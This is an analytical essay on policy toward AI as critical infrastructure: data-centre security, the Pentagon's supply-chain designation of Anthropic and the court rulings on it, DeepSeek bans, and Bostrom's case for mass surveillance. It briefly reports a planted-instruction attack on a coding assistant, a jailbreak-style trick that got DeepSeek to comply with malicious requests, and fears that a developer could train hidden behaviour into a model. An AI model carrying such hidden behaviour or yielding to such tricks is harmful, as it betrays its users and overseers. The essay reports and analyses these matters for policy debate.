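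This sector would be broad enough to put a Californian research laboratory in the same group as a chip factory and a fibre-optic cable, and much of it already belongs to the information technology, communications or energy sectors. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to create a sector for space systems because, officials said, space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense. Kelly and Maksimov's argument is open to the same objection, because it relies heavily on the claim that AI runs through government, finance, energy and software.

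They reply that space already had regulators with authority over its main functions, whereas AI has none equal to its risks. The distinction is fair but addresses a different test. The American Security Project avoids much of the problem by proposing a sector for AI data centres alone. The sector would cover only the largest projects, those that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, a threshold taken from a 2025 executive order on permits.

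**Disruption.** The evidence that losing AI tools would disrupt government is mixed. Kelly and Maksimov cite a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. This shows that AI is popular at work, but not that a department would stop functioning if its AI tools failed for a day. The American Security Project gives a better figure of more than 440 government uses of AI whose outputs are the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security.

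The best argument for state protection is that many products depend on models from a few companies, so one compromised model could damage all of them. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. A syntax error stopped the instructions from running, but they could have caused widespread harm without anyone touching a data centre. The incident is a stronger argument for better AI software security than for physical protection of data centres.

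Some of their other examples concern harm to the companies. Kelly and Maksimov note that losing even 0.1% of the data packets travelling between machines can stall a model's training. That would be expensive for the developer, but the public would hardly notice unless the same fault affected services they used.

Gaps in the existing rules are easiest to show for the buildings themselves. No general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. Cloud services that host federal systems must meet government security standards, but those standards don't apply to private operators of critical infrastructure, who make up 70 to 77% of all such operators by the American Security Project's estimate. Companies often have no duty to report a physical break-in to anyone.

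A new sector may not be the only way to fill these gaps. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that frontier models would one day have critical infrastructure status, but perhaps within the information technology or telecommunications sectors. CISA's director can already add companies under ANCHOR-CI. The government is also planning a centre through which AI companies would exchange threat information and brief officials, although Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had no timeline. In 2024, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found well-established channels of this kind for cyber security but no equivalent for AI.

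Government coordination would probably bring some benefit, because no AI company can defend the electricity grid or gather intelligence on foreign hackers. How much benefit depends on how well the government coordinates. Hayden predicted a turf war, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in AI policy under Trump. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually get the critical infrastructure designation, but said the sixteen existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

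The case for treating AI as its own protected sector is therefore strongest on the need for coordination and weakest on whether the industry is coherent enough to count as one sector. A sector limited to the largest data centres would be easier to justify than one covering the whole industry, but it would leave out shared models, which are the most convincing example of how a failure in AI could cause disruption.

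### The dangers that the proposals name

Kelly and Maksimov are mainly worried about attacks on AI systems. Attackers might corrupt training data, steal a model's weights (its internal numbers), or copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. They also mention disruption of chip supplies and attacks on the substations and cables that data centres need.

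The American Security Project covers more physical risks, from disloyal employees and Chinese components to floods and power shortages. It also describes a danger that data centres pose to their surroundings. An attacker who controlled a data centre's workload could raise or lower its power demand by more than 100 megawatts, perhaps causing failures across the local grid. Kelly and Maksimov similarly warn that large sites could destabilise a region's power if they disconnected suddenly. This is one of the few ways a data centre can itself be a security threat, and it doesn't depend on how intelligent its models are.

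Neither proposal names human extinction or AI escaping human control as a danger. *The Invisible Backbone* comes closest, because it calls for research on AI safety as well as security, but by safety it means building robust systems. Its example of a human weakness is that people check a machine's output less carefully once they trust it. It also quotes an instruction from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Kelly and Maksimov quote the instruction only to show how fast the armed forces are adopting AI.

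The case for designation would be equally strong if AI could never escape human control, so it does not depend on arguments about extinction. Some of the measures, such as better protection for model weights, could still help reduce the risk of extinction as well. Others would alarm someone who fears extinction. For example, the American Security Project wants at least $500 billion of additional investment in computing by 2030, so that spare data centres can take over when others fail, compared with $2 billion for physical and cyber defences.

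### Strikes on data centres in wartime

Data centres have already been physically attacked. On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guard struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. CyberScoop reported that the attacks disrupted important internet services, as did Ukrainian drone strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries. In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed that they had nearly destroyed a data centre used by Russian military and energy companies.

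Accounts of Iran's reasons differ. Kelly and Maksimov quote Iranian state media as calling the targets "the enemy's technological infrastructure". The American Security Project says Iranian media presented the strikes as a way to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. The difference matters because, under the laws of war, an attacker may strike a civilian building only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and American ownership is not enough. American forces used AI for targeting in the war, but this alone does not show that they ran it in the three targeted buildings.

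The strikes are strong evidence that a state at war may consider data centres worth attacking, but weaker evidence for an American designation, because CISA does not operate air defences and the buildings were in the Gulf. The American Security Project itself notes that no legal framework sets out what the United States owes to privately owned, American-linked data centres abroad. An enemy planning an attack inside the United States might not choose a data centre. Kelly and Maksimov expect it to look for the easiest way to cause the greatest disruption, and they point to lightly guarded electrical substations, some of which one armed person could damage.

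### Would designation widen surveillance of critics?

In *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, Boguslaw makes the main civil liberties argument against designation, which is that the new status would let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information on American citizens. According to the magazine's sources, it would "serve largely" to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. Boguslaw mentions *The Invisible Backbone* as part of the campaign.

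The text of that proposal offers little support for so strong a claim. Under the proposal, the intelligence agencies would assess risks to the AI sector and share their findings with companies "as permitted by law and regulation". It contains no instruction to collect the names or views of critics, and it does not mention protest.

The American Security Project is less careful. In a passage on physical threats, it writes that "protesters and anti-AI groups" have launched homemade explosives at equipment outside data centres, and that intelligence agencies have warned of worse. Its source is a *Wired* article by Boguslaw himself about warnings of "anti-tech extremism". Whether or not the attacks happened as described, "protester" is not a useful term for someone who throws a bomb. A company that used this passage to decide whom to watch could easily start with peaceful protesters.

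The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is poorly suited to monitoring people who oppose data centres. It protects the sharing of information about cyber threats, and its definition of such a threat excludes actions protected by the First Amendment, such as peaceful protest and most political speech. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The government may use what it receives for certain purposes beyond computer security, such as preventing a specific threat of death or serious injury, but a list of people who spoke against a data centre at a planning meeting falls well outside the act. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not extend the act, because it never depended on a company's sector.

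Recent proposals for AI companies follow a similar pattern. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Latta offered to the House of Representatives, would give an antitrust exemption to organisations that share information about certain AI security risks, provided they share it in good faith and "exclusively" for a security purpose. The section concerns risks from frontier models, and its scope depends on how it defines a covered risk. In a letter reported by SecurityBrief US, industry groups asked for consistent rules on reporting incidents, joint testing, and "trusted information sharing" with AI developers. The last phrase is vague enough to cover many things, though the letter's other requests concern computer security.

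A weaker version of Boguslaw's objection still holds. Companies do not need the 2015 act to tell the police about a protest, because much of the information is public and no general rule forbids them to pass it on. Sledge and Biddle found in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) that police in Philadelphia were already scanning social media for posts against AI data centres. The American Prospect has reported that Anthropic monitors activists and sometimes reports suspects to the police. All this happened without a designation, which shows that such surveillance does not require one, but also that the limits in the 2015 act do little to prevent it.

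A designation could change how much of this happens. Part of the job of many counter-terrorism and intelligence offices is to protect critical infrastructure. If AI were designated a critical infrastructure sector, these offices would have a standing reason to write about threats to it and a ready list of companies to warn. Another law, from 2002, exempts from public records requests information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. The exemption covers physical threats as well as cyberattacks, so people named in a company's submission might never find out. Whether this would happen depends on the officials concerned and can't be predicted from the proposals.

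Proponents' published case predates Boguslaw's article and does not directly answer the charge. Their stated reason for wanting a designation, which Maksimov gives in the press release by Justice, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, is that an attack on AI could disable several industries at once and that companies cannot prevent this alone. That does not explain what would stop officials from using the designation against critics. An obvious safeguard would be to copy the 2015 act's exclusion of First Amendment activity into any memorandum that creates the sector, and to apply it to physical threats too.

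Kelly and Maksimov want the lead agency to help speed up construction, for example through streamlined permits. Opponents of particular data centres might have more to fear from this than from surveillance, because a faster process may leave residents less time to object. However, the American Security Project notes that federal law cannot replace local land use and zoning approvals.

### From designation to criminal penalties

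American states have their own critical infrastructure laws, some of which restrict protest. After the 2016 and 2017 demonstrations against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, more than a dozen states raised the penalties for trespassing on or damaging critical infrastructure. Oklahoma's 2017 law, an early example, makes it a felony to enter a critical infrastructure facility intending to damage it or impede its operations. An organisation that conspires with the offender can face ten times the fine.

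A federal designation would not automatically bring data centres under these laws, because each state has its own definition. Oklahoma's original list includes refineries, power stations, telephone switching offices and steelworks, but not data centres. Other definitions are looser. Georgia's domestic terrorism law, also from 2017, covers physical or virtual systems that provide services to the public, including finance and communication. A prosecutor could argue that many data centres qualify, although the law applies to serious crimes, not simple trespass.

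Several steps therefore separate a federal designation from a protester's conviction. A state's law must cover data centres, by name or through a broad definition. A protester must then enter or obstruct one, the police must make an arrest, and a prosecutor must choose the special law over ordinary trespass law. A federal designation would help with the first step, mainly by giving legislators a respectable reason to add data centres to a list of protected sites.

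Such laws can affect protest even when no one is prosecuted. In 2018, Louisiana added pipelines to its definition of critical infrastructure and made unauthorised entry punishable by up to five years in prison. Within months, officers had used the law to arrest more than a dozen people in connection with protests against the Bayou Bridge pipeline. The district attorney declined to prosecute them in 2021. By then they had faced possible felony charges for almost three years, and the pipeline had been operating for two years.

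Britain is the clearest example of protecting a building and restricting protest being separate decisions. The Public Order Act 2023 created an offence of interfering with "key national infrastructure", with a maximum sentence of twelve months in prison. The Act's list includes roads, railways, airports, oil and gas facilities, power stations and newspaper printing works, but not data centres. Kyle's announcement the following year that data centres were "critical national infrastructure" did not add them to the list, because that is a separate administrative status despite the similar name. People who block the entrance to a data centre can still face older charges, such as aggravated trespass or obstructing a highway.

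Ministers can extend the list by regulations, which Parliament may approve or reject but not amend. In late 2025 they proposed adding the life sciences industry, after protests at sites connected with animal testing. Ministers could add data centres in the same way, without a new act.

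## AI companies named as security risks

A government can guard data centres while distrusting a company whose models run in them. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable frontier models, a risk to national security. Three months later, the White House told security agencies to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries.

A supply chain risk finding is a formal decision that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from government contracts. The Pentagon can make one under either of two American statutes, which define the risk differently. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had won its case under one statute and lost under the other. Most restrictions on Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek rest on other laws.

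### The power to exclude a supplier

Congress created the older power in 2010 because it feared that buying information technology from around the world had exposed military systems to attack. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that, under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or degrade it. Military instructions from 2012 named "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements" as the likely culprits.

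Before using this power, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered. The department's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The secretary may then exclude the supplier, even as a subcontractor, from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and military command. Section 3252 does not let the secretary control other agencies' purchases or stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

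The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 contains a similar power, in section 4713 of title 41. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it "rarely used". The act's definition of risk is broader, since it covers risks from "any person" and the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. Companies can challenge a decision under this act only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

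The Pentagon had never applied the section 3252 label to an American company, according to a March opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). Earlier uses are hard to count because the section lets the Pentagon withhold information about them. In September 2025 the government issued the first public exclusion order under the 2018 act, against the Swiss software company Acronis, though it did so under a neighbouring section. Huawei and Kaspersky, the Chinese and Russian companies often cited as precedents, lost their government business mainly because Congress passed laws naming them.

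### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding on each attack.

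In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly practical reasons. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing, and he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In a January 2026 essay he also gave a political reason, calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

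Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

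On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, relying on both statutes. Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract on March 4, the day the formal notice reached Anthropic.

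Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost while the Pentagon found a replacement. On March 9 the company sued in California over section 3252 and in Washington over the 2018 act.

### What the government said it feared

Some of the reasons in Michael's memorandum were technical. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He argued that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

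His other reasons concerned the company's conduct. He wrote that the risk had grown from manageable to unacceptable during the negotiations. By his account, it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It rose further when Anthropic used the talks for publicity and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and when its leaders questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

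The evidence for two of these complaints is thin. The "approval role" was an offer of flexibility. By Michael's own account, Anthropic had said in December that officials could call to request an exception to one of its restrictions. The questioning was a remark by an Anthropic executive to a contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connected the remark with Palantir, a defence software company, and the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

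The government's main technical reason also failed. Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. On March 17 Michael was still warning the California court that Anthropic might cut off Claude during an operation, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government still feared that Anthropic in particular might train hidden behaviour into a future version, because it did not trust the company. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in Washington, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

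The government therefore named Anthropic's refusal, and the influence it might have over military operations, as the threat. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He showed little fear of the technology itself. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and he had told the armed forces that adopting AI too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The Pentagon feared that Claude would have too many restrictions, whereas people who worry about extinction fear that an AI system will escape its restrictions. The D.C. Circuit's majority took up the Pentagon's concern when it wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

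When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote that Anthropic and Amodei were "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and he mocked the company's "defective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider extinction from AI one of the world's most important problems. But Hegseth did not mention extinction. He used the phrase to accuse the company of hypocrisy, and he complained that it had tried to "strong-arm" the military. Trump's post the same day used a more ordinary political insult, calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

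In September a senior Pentagon official dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could wipe out humanity as mere fear of change, according to a headline on the Chinese financial news site that published 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*. The remark came six months after the designation and can't show why Hegseth made that decision.

### Two courts on the same decision

Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On August 27 she entered final judgment for Anthropic and struck down the section 3252 designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment and had acted without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the statute's definition, which covers covert sabotage, not openly stated contract terms, and that Hegseth had skipped required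 steps. His department had not told Congress which milder measures it considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the intelligence office. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin based her finding of retaliation on what officials wrote and when they acted. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, and officials raised no supply chain concern in writing until the dispute became public. The government punished the company the day after Amodei's public refusal. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, but Lin held that it had not proved this. She also noted that officials had since discussed working with Anthropic on cyber security, using its Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. She wrote that an "empty invocation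 of national security" does not give the government free rein to punish its critics.

A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He had some legal basis for saying this despite Lin's ruling, because the designation under the 2018 act was still in force. The D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend that designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

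On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, so the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

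The different definitions explain why only one designation survived, but not why the courts disagreed about motive, since retaliation for speech would be unconstitutional under either statute. The evidence on motive is mixed. Lin read "strong-arm" in Trump's post as a complaint about public pressure, but the post next accuses Anthropic of forcing the military to obey its terms of service, which supports the D.C. Circuit. Michael's memorandum is better evidence for Lin, because he listed hostility in the press as one reason the risk had risen.

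The breadth of the measures also supports her. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that this order had no basis in statute. The Pentagon may have had a lawful reason to exclude Claude from its systems but gone much further to punish the company.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. A political settlement looked possible in early September, when the commerce secretary said Anthropic had resolved its differences with the government, but the Pentagon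 insisted the label stood.

### How good is the case for the label?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This is the best argument for the designation, because a commander needs to know that a system will work and can't easily check what a company has trained into it. Claude might also reach the Pentagon inside another contractor's product, so cancelling Anthropic's own contracts might not be enough. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying every contractor's use of the model.

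But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Anthropic had also offered to help with its own replacement. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that a government that distrusts Claude can simply stop doing business with the company. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem of contractors' products, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred.

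Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 act covered deceptive and deliberately subversive conduct, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, adds in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could allow the act to be used to coerce suppliers. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures could discourage experts from discussing catastrophic misuse of AI.

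The Pentagon had a strong case for refusing to depend on Anthropic, whose terms it could not accept, but a much weaker one for calling the company a security risk. Ordinary purchasing decisions could have given it most of the protection that the label did. The harm to Anthropic could have been large, since the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

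### DeepSeek and other Chinese companies

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. Within days its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and governments began to restrict it almost immediately.

| Government | Date | Measure | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | How it collected and stored personal data |
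| Taiwan | February 2025 | Ban in the public sector | Leaks of data to China |
| Australia | February 2025 | Ban on government devices | Access to data by a foreign government |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | Suspension of new downloads | Breaches of privacy law |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban in public administration | Access to data by the Chinese state |
| United States | December 2025 | Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems | National security |

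Several American states, starting with Texas, also banned the app from government devices.

The strongest allegation concerns DeepSeek's handling of user data. Its privacy policy said that it kept the data on servers in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. South Korea's regulator found that the app had sent what users typed, without proper consent, to a company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. That does little to reassure foreign officials, who worry about what Chinese law allows the state to demand.

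The evidence on censorship is also good. Anyone could confirm that DeepSeek's chatbot avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese state narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. It also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and the models it tested are now old.

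The allegation of military ties is harder to assess. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and pointed to its appearance in military procurement records. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the Chinese army could use them without the company's help. In January 2025 the US government restricted exports of American technology to Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, on similar grounds, saying that Zhipu's research helped modernise China's military.

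A ban on DeepSeek on government devices is easy to defend, because officials handle sensitive information and can use other chatbots with little disruption. The objection is that such bans often fail to distinguish the app, which sends data to China, from the downloadable model, which an agency can run on its own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. DeepSeek can't reach a model running on an isolated network, just as Anthropic can't reach Claude on a military one. In both cases, the remaining fear is that the developer has trained the model to do something that testers will miss. This fear is more reasonable about DeepSeek, because Chinese law can compel the company to help China's intelligence services, while Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly and answered to no foreign intelligence service.

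In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Nine days later, the District Court for the Northern District of California relied on that decision when it ruled that Anthropic should also have had a hearing first. In September the D.C. Circuit decided that the lack of advance notice had not harmed Anthropic, because the company had since presented its objections and had not changed Hegseth's mind.

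### Where extinction comes in

None of these governments cited the risk of extinction. The case against Anthropic and the case for keeping DeepSeek off officials' phones did not depend on whether AI could ever escape human control.

Of the four possible links between extinction arguments and security measures, the Anthropic designation comes closest to the one in which officials treat belief in the danger as a warning sign. The main evidence is Hegseth's remarks about effective altruism. But believing in extinction risk was not enough to make a company suspect. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. The most important difference was that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI had reached a deal. Anthropic's safety views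 contributed indirectly, since they were part of why it refused, and Hegseth then used those views to portray the refusal as arrogance.

The bans on DeepSeek's app have no link to extinction arguments. Some other measures against Chinese companies may serve both national and wider aims. A government protects itself from hackers by keeping a model that readily helps with malicious requests out of sensitive systems. Restricting a developer's access to advanced technology might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it might also push Chinese developers to build their own supply of chips, beyond the reach of any future American controls.

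## Arguments from extinction for surveillance and for control of data centres

Unlike the governments that restricted Anthropic and DeepSeek, some writers on existential risk mention extinction. They discuss measures far more drastic than barring a supplier: cameras on every person, inspectors in every large data centre, and air strikes on data centres that breach a treaty. In Floyd's terms, the writers are at most making requests, because they cannot carry out these measures themselves.

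Some of these measures involve monitoring people, because anyone might one day be able to build a weapon of mass destruction. Others involve monitoring chips, because at present only someone with a very large number of them can train the most powerful AI systems. Monitoring chips intrudes much less on ordinary life. Most proposals about AI start with chips, though some also restrict people.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

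In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than wise policy.

Bostrom imagines a history in which atomic bombs turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, anyone could release the same energy by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, and they could not eliminate glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy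 many cities.

His argument has five steps:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions.
2. Present conditions have three relevant features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
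3. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself. Nobody can change the motives of every dangerous person, and secrecy, deterrence and control of materials would fail against some technologies.
4. What remains is preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt, which may require constant surveillance of everyone, and global governance strong enough to bind every state.
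5. The possibility of a black ball is therefore a reason to develop these powers, and the reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

Bostrom's case for surveillance applies mainly to technologies like the easy bomb, which let one person or a small group do the damage. Where powerful states have an incentive to attack first, his remedy is global governance. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make that problem worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control over their populations. He counts a race to build superintelligence among the problems of incentives, because a developer might launch an unsafe system for fear of losing its lead. The best-known argument for watching everyone is therefore not mainly about the danger from AI, although his example uses AI to do the monitoring.

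His example is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and sound. AI programs classify the wearer's activity. If they detect something suspicious, an official in a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors check the officials for abuse.

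Bostrom calculates that the surveillance system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output if its cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He assumes that figure and does not present it as an estimate of the current cost. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money by reducing crime.

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its harms, and he warns that it could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views. Even building the system and leaving it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Futurism reported that he spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" in a TED talk. His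 practical suggestions are modest, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and tighter control over who can buy equipment for making DNA.

### How well the premises hold

Some future technology could plausibly be this dangerous, but it is hard to predict when one will arrive, and the hypothesis includes no date. A case for building the system soon therefore also needs a reason to expect a black ball within decades, and before there are adequate defences against it. Biotechnology is the most plausible source, since a pathogen can spread without further help from the person who releases it.

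Bostrom's threshold is also lower than extinction. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from such a loss, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. He chose the lower threshold because he thought that preventing a disaster on this scale could justify drastic measures.

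There is good evidence that a few people would use such a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. If one person in a million had similar aims, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. But causing mass destruction is difficult even for those who want to. Aum had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. The premise is strong only for a technology that removes most of this difficulty.

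Bostrom's case against milder measures is weaker, at least for AI. He accepts that restricting materials works well when they are scarce. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips, so in this respect AI resembles the real atomic bomb more than his imaginary one made of glass and batteries. While that remains true, governments have a way to control the most powerful systems without watching everyone. This control would no longer be enough if a small group could cause a catastrophe with a model run on ordinary computers.

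Surveillance might also fail. If the system identified all 8,000 would-be destroyers but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about eight million innocent people, a thousand for every would-be destroyer. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but this ratio is ten times worse. The system would also have to recognise preparations for a kind of attack that nobody had yet seen, and cover every country, since one unwatched laboratory might be enough to carry out an attack. Harsh policing might also give more people a reason to want destruction.

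Waiting until the danger is clear would avoid many of these drawbacks. Bostrom replies that such a system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. This is a real difficulty, but if the mere possibility of an unknown weapon justifies building the system in advance, the case for it would not weaken however long the world went without such a weapon. Hobson and Corry accuse Bostrom of an "uncritical embrace of security logics". "Uncritical" is unfair given his caveats, but they do not solve the problem that the absence of a weapon could never count against his argument.

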